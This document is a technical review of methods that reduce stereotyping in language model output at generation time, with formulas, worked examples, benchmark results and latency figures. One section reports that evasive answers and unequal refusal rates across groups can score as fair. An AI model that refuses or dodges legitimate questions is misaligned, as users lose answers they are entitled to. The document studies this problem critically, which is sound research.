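where k runs from 1 to K. (The numbering in the paper would divide by zero at the first token, so this version counts the token being scored.) The scorer computes both probabilities itself, so it can rate text from any model, including a closed one.

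#### One round of the search

Suppose a manager asks why a colleague missed a deadline. In this example, each word is one token, a segment is four tokens long, and the software keeps two of four candidates.

| Candidate | π / π_ref for each token | Reward | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| She may have struggled | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 1.3 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Deadlines can slip when | 1.1, 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.21 | Yes |
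| Women with children often | 0.6, 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 | −0.80 | No |
| People from her country | 0.5, 0.4, 1.0, 0.5 | −1.32 | No |

For the last candidate, the logarithms are −0.69, −0.92, 0 and −0.69. Dividing them by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adding the results gives −1.32.

Dividing by k gives early tokens far more weight. In a 512-token answer, the first 128 tokens have about 80 per cent of the total weight and the last 128 have about 4 per cent. A candidate with a good opening can therefore still score higher than other candidates even if it later includes a stereotype. The scores can still distinguish two continuations of the same opening, because the early tokens contribute equally to both.

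#### Why the user has to wait

In the next round, the model writes two continuations for each survivor. "She may have struggled" might continue with "as women often do" or "because of her age", which lower its total to −0.14 and −0.03. The continuations of "Deadlines can slip when" might score 0.25 and 0.23. Both survivors of this round then begin with "Deadlines can slip when", and "She may have struggled", which led after the first round, is dropped. If the product had already displayed those words, it would have to delete them from the screen.

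The software cannot display any text until it has chosen a segment. If it keeps only one candidate per round, it can release each segment as soon as it makes the choice. With 128-token segments and 20 milliseconds per token, the first text would appear after 2.56 seconds plus the time for scoring. If it keeps several candidates, it can safely release only the text they all share. BiasFilter makes its final choice after the last segment, so a 512-token answer would appear after more than ten seconds.

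The search also requires more computation. With eight candidates in each round, the model generates 4,096 tokens to produce a 512-token answer. A chip can process the candidates in parallel, so the answer need not take eight times as long, but the operator can serve fewer users.

Cheng and colleagues compared segment lengths on one NVIDIA A800 data-centre chip and found that about 128 tokens gave the best balance between bias and running time. Shorter segments took more computation, and longer ones gave the scorer too little influence. The comparison covers total running time, so it does not show how long users would wait for the first text.

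#### Results

The main test used 800 prompts from *CEB* (2024), a bias benchmark. Answers could be up to 512 tokens long, and the software scored the text every 128 tokens. It considered up to 8 candidates per step and kept 4 (the beam width). GPT-4 rated the finished answers, with lower scores meaning less bias. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the lowest score among six other methods.

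| Task and subject | No filter | BiasFilter | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, age | 18.0 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| Continuation, gender | 15.8 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| Continuation, race | 18.3 | 12.4 | 16.8 |
| Continuation, religion | 14.0 | 9.4 | 12.1 |
| Conversation, age | 19.4 | 19.1 | 16.5 |
| Conversation, gender | 12.0 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Conversation, race | 20.4 | 17.1 | 17.7 |
| Conversation, religion | 16.4 | 12.8 | 13.1 |

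BiasFilter clearly reduced bias in text continuations. Its gains were smaller in conversation, which is closer to how people use a chatbot, and all six other methods did better on age bias there.

The averages are hard to interpret because GPT-4's instructions describe scores from 0 to 39 as neutral. An average of 18.0 would result if 10 per cent of answers scored 90 and the rest 10, and cutting the biased share to 1 per cent would lower it to 10.8. The same averages could also come from answers that were all neutral, with and without the filter. To tell these cases apart, an operator would need to know the share of answers above 40.

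Seven of the eight baseline scores, those without a filter, are identical to those published in *CEB* the year before. Cheng and colleagues may have reused them. If they did, and GPT-4's ratings had changed in the meantime, some of the apparent improvement would be due to the change in grading.

In a second test, on multi-turn conversations, the filter reduced the share of biased dialogues in most cases but often left it high. It cut Llama 3's share from 89.1 to 43.6 per cent in conversations where users gave negative feedback, but Llama 2's share stayed at 88.5 per cent when answers had to follow a fixed format.

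All the tested models date from 2023 and 2024. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Redirected, Not Removed* that newer models still produce stereotypes on some tasks. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to fill a blank in sentences such as "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred" by choosing from a list of castes or other groups. When the models answered, they chose the stereotyped option about 99 per cent of the time. If every draw had a 99 per cent chance of being stereotyped, eight independent draws would include a non-stereotyped answer only 8 per cent of the time, so a filter would usually have nothing better to choose.

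### Scoring each step with a process reward model

A *process reward model* scores each step of an answer instead of only the result. Researchers first used such models to check solutions to math problems.

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, use one for decisions such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. A language model works through the case 32 times, and the fairness model scores every step of the reasoning. Each attempt then votes on the decision with a weight proportional to

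exp(average score / τ)

In one case, an attempt based on the defendant's record scored 0.93 and an attempt that cited his race scored 0.70. With τ = 0.2, the first attempt's vote counts about three times as much as the second's. On a well-known dataset of US defendants, the method reduced the gap in false positives between Black and white people by 25 to 75 per cent without lowering accuracy. Because the vote needs all 32 attempts, the method suits a yes-or-no decision better than a streamed letter.

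#### Selecting, revising and self-auditing

Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, applies the idea to single words. The judge is GPT-4o-mini with a written instruction, and it gives each proposed word a fairness score and a fluency score from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. The paper compares three ways of using these scores:

- *Best-of-N* has the model propose several words and keeps the one with the best combined score.
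- *Critique and revise* starts with one word. If its fairness score is below 0.8, the judge explains the problem, for example that the word implies surgeons are men, and the model proposes another.
- *Self-audit* has the model check its own word against eight written rules, one for each category of bias. One rule forbids stereotypes about the roles or abilities of men and women. If the model finds a violation, it states the reason and revises the word.

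Raheem presents self-audit as a method that can work without a separate judge. In the published algorithm, though, the software accepts a revision only if the judge's score improves. The results therefore do not show how well a model corrects itself without a judge.

The first test had 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences, each with one word missing. The table shows the average fairness scores.

| Model and language | No intervention | Best-of-N | Critique and revise | Self-audit |
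|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Urdu | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2, English | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2, Urdu | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3, English | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3, Urdu | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5, English | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, Urdu | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

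Critique and revise scored highest in every row, with gains of 0.34 to 0.39 in English and 0.25 to 0.30 in Urdu. Best-of-N hardly helped the three smaller models (3 to 4 billion parameters) because they tended to generate nearly the same word each time. A critique prompts the model to try a different word.

#### Loss of fluency in longer text

In a second test, much harder than filling a blank, the models continued ten English prompts by 20 words each, with a check at every word. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with critique and revise or self-audit, and its fluency stayed above 0.78. The smaller models became much less fluent, and Llama's score fell as low as 0.14 with Best-of-N. Raheem suggests that stopping at every word prevents small models from planning a sentence, and proposes checking whole sentences instead. Ten prompts are too few to detect small differences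 between methods, though they can show an effect this large.

#### Extra model calls

Most words carry no bias, so Raheem also tested a *gate*, an extra model call that checks whether a word could reinforce a stereotype. The full method runs only on words the gate flags. The table gives the average number of calls per word with GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary generation uses one call per word.

| Method | Calls to the writing model | Calls to the judge | Total |
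|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 3.00 | 1.65 | 4.65 |
| Best-of-N with gate | 2.39 | 0.19 | 2.58 |
| Critique and revise | 1.08 | 1.15 | 2.23 |
| Critique and revise with gate | 2.21 | 0.51 | 2.72 |
| Self-audit | 2.65 | 1.40 | 4.05 |
| Self-audit with gate | 2.72 | 0.32 | 3.04 |

An operator who runs the model directly can read the most likely words from a single calculation, which cuts the calls to the writing model for Best-of-N from three to one. For critique and revise, the gate increased the total because most words needed no revision. The gate also depends heavily on the model, returning yes for 13 per cent of words with GPT-4o-mini but for over 95 per cent with Gemma.

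If each call takes half a second and the calls run one after another, critique and revise takes about 1.1 seconds per word, or almost four minutes for a 200-word letter. A small judge on the operator's own hardware would be faster, but checking every word this way is currently practical only for very short texts.

### Whether the bias scores can be trusted

#### The grader may share the scorer's preferences

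GPT-4 used the same written instructions to choose the pairs that trained BiasFilter's scorer and to rate the final answers. In Raheem's study, GPT-4o-mini judged the words during generation and graded the results, including its own text when it was also the writing model.

If the scorer that selects a continuation and the grader that evaluates it share preferences, measured fairness can improve when actual fairness has not. Suppose eight candidates are equally fair and the scorer makes random errors. On average, the highest score will overstate that candidate's fairness by 1.4 standard deviations of the scorer's error. A grader that makes the same errors would report a gain, but one with unrelated errors would not.

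*Preference Leakage* (2025) measured a related problem, in which judges favour models trained on text from models related to the judge. The effect averaged 8.9 per cent when the judge and the model that supplied the text belonged to the same series, and 2.8 per cent when they belonged to different series. Using a judge from another developer is therefore a sensible precaution, although models trained on similar data may still share some preferences.

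Cheng and colleagues also used a separate classifier that measures how favourably a text describes a group. Llama 3's scores on this measure improved in seven of the eight combinations of task and subject. This gives some independent support for BiasFilter, but text that flatters a group also scores highly.

Scoring each passage separately can also miss unfairness across many passages, as the surgeon example shows. When nurses "looked to" the new lead surgeon, GPT-4o-mini continued with "him", and the passage got a fairness score of 0.3. The revised version said "her" and scored 1.0. Neither pronoun is unfair in a single story. But if the filter turned every surgeon into a woman, the answers would fail a group fairness rule that requires similar rates for men and women, even if each one scored 1.0.

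#### Agreement with human judges

Raheem's study included no human ratings. For the benchmark used to test BiasFilter, *CEB* reports a comparison in which 20 volunteers rated samples of the answers. Llama 3's continuations about age received an average score of 22.2 from people and 18.0 from GPT-4, while those about religion received 10.5 and 14.0. These differences are smaller than BiasFilter's 7.2-point gain on age in continuation but much larger than its 0.3-point gain in conversation. Even where the averages are similar, people and GPT-4 may have objected to different answers.

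Other studies compared individual judgements by models and people. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.4-mini and human annotators reached 0.79 when judging whether an answer was stereotyped, while two people reached 0.87. Hall and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini matched human labels on 75 per cent of reasoning steps, while people matched each other on 88 per cent. The model often flagged steps that merely mentioned a group, and it missed some implicit bias.

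In both studies, the human annotators were among the paper's authors, and they may read the instructions more alike than outsiders would. The choice of annotators can greatly affect how closely a model agrees with them. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of two panels. The model's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. That test did not concern bias, but people could plausibly differ at least as much over whether a remark is demeaning. A panel for a bias filter should include members of the groups that the remarks are about.

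Showing people the judge's reasoning can also inflate their agreement with the judge. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, annotators disagreed with some of the judge's labels but accepted many of these after seeing its explanations. The researchers rightly do not count this as independent agreement.

#### Evasive answers can score as fair

BiasFilter can make a reply much less offensive but leave the question unanswered, as one of Cheng and colleagues' own examples of success shows. A user asks for three innate or external reasons why women are often associated with sewing. Without the filter, the model replies that women are less capable in technical fields. With BiasFilter, it says that biology should not dictate social roles and that people should choose their own work, but it gives none of the three reasons. A useful answer could have mentioned girls' schooling,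 exclusion from other trades and the need for paid work at home.

An answer about the causes of a stereotype might score worse than an evasive one. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* that judges can mistake acknowledging a bias for expressing it. They had their judge compare answers for different groups and rate bias, acknowledgement, relevance and refusal separately. The judge's bias ratings correlated well with those of 47 people.

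In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) had four small language models judge outright refusals. Llama 3.1 had refused 43 of 60 requests that mentioned North Koreans and 20 of 60 that mentioned Americans, and the judges also read refusals from a second set of requests. Two judges flagged most answers, refusals or not. The other two rated at least 85 per cent of refusals as unbiased, so including the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look fairer. The four judges were weaker than GPT-4, but even a perfect judge could not detect unequal refusal rates by reading one answer at a time.

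Choosing among candidates could widen the gap in how often a model refuses requests about different groups. Suppose a model refuses 5 per cent of requests about one group and 15 per cent about another, and the scorer always ranks refusals highest. With eight independent candidates, at least one will be a refusal 34 per cent of the time for the first group and 73 per cent for the second, so the gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 39.

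Cheng and colleagues measured bias, fluency and variety but not whether the answers did what the user asked. Raheem's fluency score doesn't measure this either, since a polite refusal can be fluent. An operator could also score each candidate on whether it answers the request, and reject unnecessary refusals before comparing the rest for bias.

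## Reducing bias by changing the model's internal computation

Choosing among candidate answers fails when every candidate contains a stereotype. An operator with enough access to the model can instead change the calculation that produces the next token, making a fairer word more likely. The software then generates only one answer and can display each token immediately.

In 2021, Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced DExperts, which runs two smaller models beside the main one: an "expert" trained on acceptable text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text. It raises the main model's logits for tokens to which the expert gives a higher logit than the anti-expert does, and lowers them for the rest.

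### FairSteer

*Activation steering* adds a vector to the model's activation at one layer, and the remaining layers continue from the result. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to move a model from stereotyped answers towards neutral ones.

Their training examples come mainly from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. In one question, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have arranged a meeting, and the model must say who forgot about it. The options are the older person, the younger person and "not enough information", which is correct here. Other BBQ questions include the facts needed to choose a person.

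The first step is to detect bias. A linear classifier reads the activation a at one layer and calculates

p(unbiased) = σ(w · a + b)

where training sets w and b, and σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. It resembles the classifiers that read activations for harm. The researchers also trained it on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with every answer labelled unbiased, so that it would not flag multiple-choice answers in general. The classifiers were over 90 per cent accurate in the middle layers, and the best layer for steering was between the 13th and the 15th in all six models tested.

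The second step produces the steering vector. The researchers took 110 BBQ questions and made two versions of each, one ending with the neutral answer and one with the stereotyped answer. The vector is the average difference between their activations:

v = (1/110) × Σ [a(neutral version) − a(stereotyped version)]

(The paper's own labels for the two versions would reverse the sign, but its description of the vector matches this formula.)

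The third step applies the vector only if p(unbiased) is below 0.5:

new a = a + v

If each activation had just two numbers, and the average was (1, 3) for neutral versions and (4, 1) for stereotyped ones, v would be (−3, 2). Adding v to a flagged activation of (5, 1) would change it to (2, 3). Activations that the classifier did not flag would stay the same.

#### Results

The table shows scores before and after steering. BBQ and MMLU scores are percentages of correct answers. The last column gives GPT-4's average bias rating for text continuations from *CEB*, where lower is better.

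| Model | BBQ | MMLU | CEB bias rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 32.2 → 46.3 | 47.1 → 46.7 | 21.2 → 20.4 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 48.6 → 74.0 | 53.5 → 53.4 | 23.4 → 19.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 71.0 → 90.2 | 68.4 → 68.3 | 19.4 → 19.2 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 41.3 → 65.4 | 49.9 → 49.6 | 17.7 → 15.5 |
| Vicuna, 13B | 63.7 → 77.7 | 55.9 → 55.8 | 20.3 → 14.2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 62.2 → 73.4 | 61.9 → 62.0 | 22.8 → 21.9 |

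The gains on BBQ are large but probably overstate the method's effect. Li and colleagues report 58,492 questions for both the classifier's BBQ data and the BBQ test, so the classifier had probably trained on most of the test questions. UNQOVER, a separate set of questions, is a more reliable test. Accuracy on it rose by 8 to 37 percentage points, although Llama 3 still reached only 58 per cent.

The MMLU scores are weak evidence that steering preserves general ability, because the classifier had learned not to trigger steering on MMLU questions. Two science tests not used in training provide stronger evidence, and no model lost more than 0.2 points on either.

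The classifier matters because applying the vector to every question lowered Llama 3's BBQ accuracy to 62.2 per cent, below its score without steering. But classifiers trained on one category of bias, such as age, were less than 80 per cent accurate on other categories. A stereotype about caste, which BBQ doesn't cover, might therefore never trigger the correction.

#### From multiple choice to open-ended writing

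Every pair of examples used to compute the steering vector contrasts a stereotype with the option "not enough information". The vector might therefore represent a tendency to decline to answer, and have little influence on how the model describes people in text where that option doesn't exist, such as a letter to a colleague. Vectors computed from different categories of bias point in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents fairness the same way across categories, but a shared preference for "not enough information" would produce the same pattern.

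The full system does more than decline to answer, since about half of BBQ's questions state the answer in the text and a model that always declined could not reach 90 per cent. Even so, the CEB results largely support the objection. Llama 3 gained 19 points on BBQ, but its bias rating for continuations barely changed. Vicuna 13B's rating improved by about six points, so the direction can also reduce bias in free writing for some models. Toxicity rose slightly in two of the six models.

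Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, object that FairSteer's classifier finds directions that accompany biased answers without showing that they cause them. They recommend *activation patching*. The software runs the model on two inputs that differ only in the person's group, copies an activation from the second run into the first, and measures the effect:

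effect = output with the copied activation − original output

An effect near zero means that this part of the model does not pass on the group's influence. Anderson and colleagues tested their framework only on tabular data, but an operator could still use patching on a pair of letters, one for Daniel and one for Danielle, to choose which layer to steer.

Another remedy is to compute the vector from the kind of text it is meant to control. *BiasGym* (2025) pairs biased paragraphs with unbiased rewrites, so the comparison does not involve the multiple-choice format. FairSteer always adds the whole vector, so the size of the correction may also need adjusting. *DSO* (2025) learns its correction by optimisation and multiplies it by a strength the operator can change. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) notes that steering research has focused on constructing corrections and has left open how to test their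 reliability in deployed products.

### Gating individual neurons

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, intervene on individual *neurons*, units that each contribute one number to a layer's calculation. Their method is meant for conversations, where a model may answer the first question fairly but give a stereotyped answer several turns later.

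It begins with *attribution*, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to biased replies. GPT-3.5-Turbo, with Claude as a second judge, gives each reply a bias score S from 0 to 1. A technique called integrated gradients then raises the neurons' activations in small steps from zero to their actual values and adds up each neuron's effect on the score:

attribution = activation × average slope of the score along the way

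A GPT-3.5 verdict has no computable gradient with respect to another model's neurons, so the calculation needs a substitute, such as the probability of the biased reply. The software ranks the neurons once by their effect in the current turn and once by bias carried over from earlier turns, then selects the top neurons from both lists. Suppressing the 25 highest-ranked neurons lowered the bias measure by 0.439, while suppressing random ones changed it little.

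*Probing* then checks whether a biased association persists. The software prompts the model with contrasting affirmative and negative questions, compares the selected neurons' activations in earlier and later turns, and calculates a memory score C.

Finally, *masking* multiplies the output of each selected neuron by a gate g. A gate of 1 leaves the neuron alone and a gate of 0 silences it. The published formula is

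g = σ(S + 0.8 × C)

which rises from 0.5 when both scores are 0 to 0.86 when both are 1. That would suppress the neurons least when bias is greatest, the opposite of what the text describes. A minus sign in front of both terms would fix this, so that the gate fell from 0.5 to 0.14. The software applies masking only above a threshold and releases the neurons when the bias subsides.

#### Multi-turn results

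The table shows the percentage of biased replies from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on FairMT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. *Pruning* permanently switches off the selected neurons.

| Type of conversation | No intervention | Pruning | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later turns refer to the group only indirectly | 42.1 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| Cues scattered over several questions | 57.1 | 43.4 | 32.7 |
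| Jailbreak attempts | 22.5 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Misinformation from the user | 38.2 | 32.1 | 27.3 |
| Negative feedback from the user | 67.0 | 35.8 | 19.1 |
| Answers in a fixed format | 35.8 | 25.5 | 8.5 |

Gating roughly halved average bias but made the model more biased when users tried to get around its safeguards. It preserved more ability than pruning, with a knowledge score of 0.93 against 0.61, because neurons involved in stereotypes also have other functions. Steering vectors did better on BBQ's race questions, where Mistral's bias score was 19.8, compared with 28.7 with gating. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the main judge both for selecting neurons and for grading the results, which raises the same doubt about shared preferences as BiasFilter's model-assigned scores.

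#### Runtime

Nadeem and colleagues timed the components on NVIDIA A100 chips:

| Component | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary forward pass | 28.1 ms per turn |
| Attribution | 703 ms per conversation |
| Probing | 71 ms per probe |
| Gating | 0.8 ms per turn |
| Masking | 0.5 ms per turn |

The paper reports an overhead of 1.3 milliseconds per turn, which counts only the last two rows. The timed conversations had five turns each, so running attribution and one probe live would add about 210 milliseconds per turn. The paper says in one place that the software uses masks prepared in advance and in another that it computes attribution once per turn. Preparing the masks in advance is faster, but then the gate needs some other way to estimate the bias in the current turn.

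The 28.1 milliseconds can't be the time for a whole reply, because a model of this size takes about that long to produce one or two tokens. If gating and masking add 1.3 milliseconds to every token, they slow generation by only about 5 per cent.

### COFT

Counterfactual decoding doesn't look for bias inside the model. It compares the next-token probabilities with those for a changed prompt and reduces the difference. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, replace the words that reveal a person's group with a neutral placeholder of the same length in tokens, and run the model on both prompts at every step. The software then mixes the two sets of logits:

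z = (1 − λ) × z_original + λ × z_masked

With λ = 0 the group has its full influence, and with λ = 1 the model generates text as if given only the masked prompt. In the main tests, λ was about 0.6.

Next, a filter permits only tokens that are plausible both after mixing and in the masked run:

min(p_mixed, p_masked) ≥ τ

The software picks the next token from those that pass and adds it to both runs. If no token passes, it picks the token with the highest mixed probability.

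#### One token, two names

Suppose an assistant is advising on a salary and has written "Ask for $" so far. The two people's prompts differ only in the name, so masking the name makes them identical. The percentages in the first three columns are invented, λ is 0.6, and τ is 0.06.

| Next token | Danielle | Daniel | Name masked | Danielle, mixed | Daniel, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 30% | 65% | 50% | 42% | 56% |
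| 91 | 55% | 30% | 45% | 50% | 39% |
| 85 | 15% | 5% | 5% | 8% | 5% |

The filter removes "85" because its masked probability is only 5 per cent. The final chance of "95" is then 46 per cent for Danielle, up from 30 per cent, and 59 per cent for Daniel, down from 65 per cent.

Mixing shrinks the gap between Danielle and Daniel, measured in log-odds between two tokens, to 1 − λ, or 40 per cent, of its original size. The filter can't remove the remaining gap between "95" and "91" because both are plausible without a name.

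The comparison also weakens if the answer reveals the group. COFT masks the prompt but not the generated text, which both runs share, so once the answer contains "Danielle" or "she", the masked run's input includes those words too. The software masks only what a name detector finds or the operator has listed, so it could miss a mention of a women's football team on a résumé.

#### What the conformal guarantee covers

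COFT sets τ by *conformal prediction*, a method that uses past errors to decide how many options to keep. Suppose an operator has 99 examples in which the true next token is known. The software gives each a score for how implausible that token looked:

score = 1 − min(p_mixed, p_masked)

It sorts the scores and uses the 90th smallest as the cut-off. If a new case comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being at or below the cut-off. This argument works for any model, however badly it predicts. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

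Pr(the true next token is among the permitted tokens) ≥ 1 − α

Fayyazi and colleagues use α = 0.1. The guarantee limits how often the filter removes the true next token. It doesn't cover how often the filter removes an unfair one, so a filter that permitted the whole vocabulary would satisfy it. If the "true" tokens come from biased text, the guarantee also limits how often the filter removes biased tokens. An open-ended letter may have no single true next token.

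When at least one token passes its filter, COFT ensures that the chosen token had a probability of at least τ with the words masked. This follows directly from the filter and requires no statistical argument. The filter thus prevents the model from writing a word that only the person's group made plausible, but the group can still influence which plausible word the model chooses.

The 90 per cent is an average over prompts. It could be 99 per cent for four fifths of them and 54 per cent for the rest, who might all belong to one group. It also applies to one step at a time. For a sequence of T tokens, the simplest bound is

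1 − T × α

which reaches zero after ten tokens. Calibrating on whole answers can give a useful bound for longer text, at the cost of more computation.

The main assumption is that the examples and the live cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The operator must therefore generate the calibration text with COFT itself, with the same settings as the live product. The masking must also be deterministic, and both runs must use the same vocabulary. Against a target of 90 per cent, the researchers measured 91 per cent on familiar prompts, 88 per cent after a change of style and 87 per cent after a change of topic.

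#### Results and extra computation

The table shows results for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. All rows except the last measure bias or toxicity, so lower is better.

| Test | No intervention | DExperts | COFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased choices on BBQ | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Gap between groups in hiring | 0.184 | 0.149 | 0.118 |
| Gap between groups in predicted reoffending | 0.161 | 0.141 | 0.119 |
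| Toxicity in open-ended text | 0.123 | 0.099 | 0.079 |
| Maths problems solved | 47.9% | 46.8% | 47.5% |

Mixing reduced bias more than the filter did. The average bias was 0.149 with mixing alone, 0.171 with the filter alone and 0.129 with both. COFT also more than halved toxicity in long summaries and answers, but this is little evidence about stereotyping, because stereotypes can be expressed politely.

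Each token requires a second run of the model. The two runs can happen in parallel, so generation slowed by only 10.2 per cent in the main timing test, from 120.4 to 108.2 tokens a second. Elsewhere the paper reports slowdowns of 10 to 25 per cent. With a 10.2 per cent slowdown, a 300-token answer that normally takes six seconds would take about 6.7. A busy server has less spare capacity for the second run, so an operator should measure the slowdown under normal load.

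### Comparing access, delay and side effects

| Method | Access needed | Added delay | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSteer | Activations at one layer | Not reported; one small calculation per step | May do little in open-ended writing |
| Neuron gating | Neurons throughout the model, and gradients for attribution | About 5% if the masks are ready | More bias in jailbreak attempts |
| COFT | Logits for the whole vocabulary | 10 to 25% | Loses information in the masked words |

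None of these methods permanently changes the model's weights, but they all need more access than an ordinary text-only API provides. COFT is the easiest to move to another model because it doesn't need activations or training, though the operator has to recalibrate it.

Fayyazi and colleagues compared COFT with a form of activation steering on Bias in Bios, a test in which models identify people's occupations. They used the best setting for each method that lowered accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. Steering reduced a measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15 and accuracy from 84.1 to 79.4 per cent. COFT reduced the bias measure to 0.11 and accuracy to 83.2 per cent. Rewriting the prompt in neutral language left the bias measure at 0.28 and accuracy at 82.5 per cent. The steering method was not FairSteer, whose classifier might have preserved more accuracy.

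### When group membership is relevant

A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman but indicates anaemia in a man. Suppose a woman asks about this result, and the model gives "normal" a probability of 95 per cent and "low" 5 per cent. With her sex masked, it gives each word 50 per cent. COFT with λ = 0.6 then gives "normal" about 76 per cent. Because the filter permits both words, the chance of a wrong answer rises from 5 per cent to about 24 per cent.

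One example that Nadeem and colleagues count as a success has a similar fault. In its original reply, the model wrote that older people might be more vulnerable to physical decline, including dental problems. With masking, it wrote that health in later life depends more on care and lifestyle than on age. The new reply is more polite but understates a real effect of age on health.

Most fairness tests would not detect this damage. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that 32 of them reward a model for treating all groups alike. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require distinguishing between groups. In one, a shop bans head coverings, and the model must choose which the shop could refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably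 accommodate religious practice. Their tests of ten models suggest that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at such questions.

COFT lets an operator exempt certain words from masking. The operator of a medical assistant could exempt words for age, sex and pregnancy, but the exemption has to depend on the question, because a fixed one would also let sex influence whether the assistant dismisses a patient's pain.

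*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models can help determine when group differences matter. They may default to treating everyone the same when asked to do everything at once. Asking them to identify the relevant group differences before deciding worked better across four benchmarks and ten models. An operator could similarly use one call before generation to check whether the group matters, and apply masking only if it doesn't. That call delays the first token, and if the model wrongly classifies sex as irrelevant to a blood test, the patient may still get the wrong answer.

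## Enforcing fairness across many answers

A model that screens job applications can give a plausible reason for every rejection and still reject far more women than men. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that when models rank equally qualified candidates, they do not reliably declare a tie, and they select demographic groups at different rates. Checking each answer separately misses such gaps, even if the software chooses the least biased of several possible answers, so the software has to count decisions across applicants.

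### Demographic parity as four counters

*Demographic parity* is group fairness applied to acceptance rates. Let n_a be the number of applicants from group a so far and n_a1 the number of them accepted, and define n_b and n_b1 in the same way for group b. Then

gap = | n_a1 / n_a − n_b1 / n_b |

and the rule holds if the gap is no larger than a limit κ. The table follows eight applicants for interview.

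| Applicant | Decision | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, man | Accept | 1 of 1 | None yet | – |
| 2, woman | Accept | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 points |
| 3, man | Reject | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 50 points |
| 4, woman | Reject | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 points |
| 5, man | Accept | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 17 points |
| 6, woman | Reject | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 33 points |
| 7, man | Reject | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 17 points |
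| 8, woman | Reject | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25 points |

When the counts are small, each decision changes the gap a lot, so operators usually ignore the gap during an initial *burn-in* period.

The counters work only with yes-or-no decisions, so the software must first extract one from the model's answer. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore treats a language model as a classifier that outputs 0 or 1. If the model explains its decision, it should state the decision first. Otherwise, a controller might reverse the decision after the user has read the explanation for it.

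### How long a gap takes to detect

The gap so far is a matter of arithmetic. Whether it reflects a lasting tendency in the model or just chance is a statistical question. Cano and colleagues give two formulas for the margin of error around an observed rate after t decisions, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong:

margin for one planned check = √( ln(2/δ) / (2t) )

margin for continuous monitoring = √( 1.1 × (2 × ln(π × ln(t) / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t )

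The first margin is correct with probability 1 − δ at any single moment. An operator who checks every day will eventually check on a day when it is wrong, and may raise a false alarm. The second margin is wider because it has to be correct at all times simultaneously. With δ = 5 per cent and 1,000 decisions, the margins are 4.3 and 9.4 percentage points.

A gap between two groups combines two uncertain rates. If each rate has a 2.5 per cent chance of error and the observed gap equals the true one, the formulas give the following numbers for ruling out equal treatment.

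| True gap | Applicants per group, one planned check | Applicants per group, continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 880 | 4,000 |
| 5 points | 3,500 | 17,000 |
| 2 points | 22,000 | 108,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed to confirm it. An employer with 1,000 applicants a year, half of them women, would need 44 years to confirm a two-point gap with a single check. These formulas are conservative, and other statistical methods need fewer decisions, but small gaps in small organisations remain very hard to detect.

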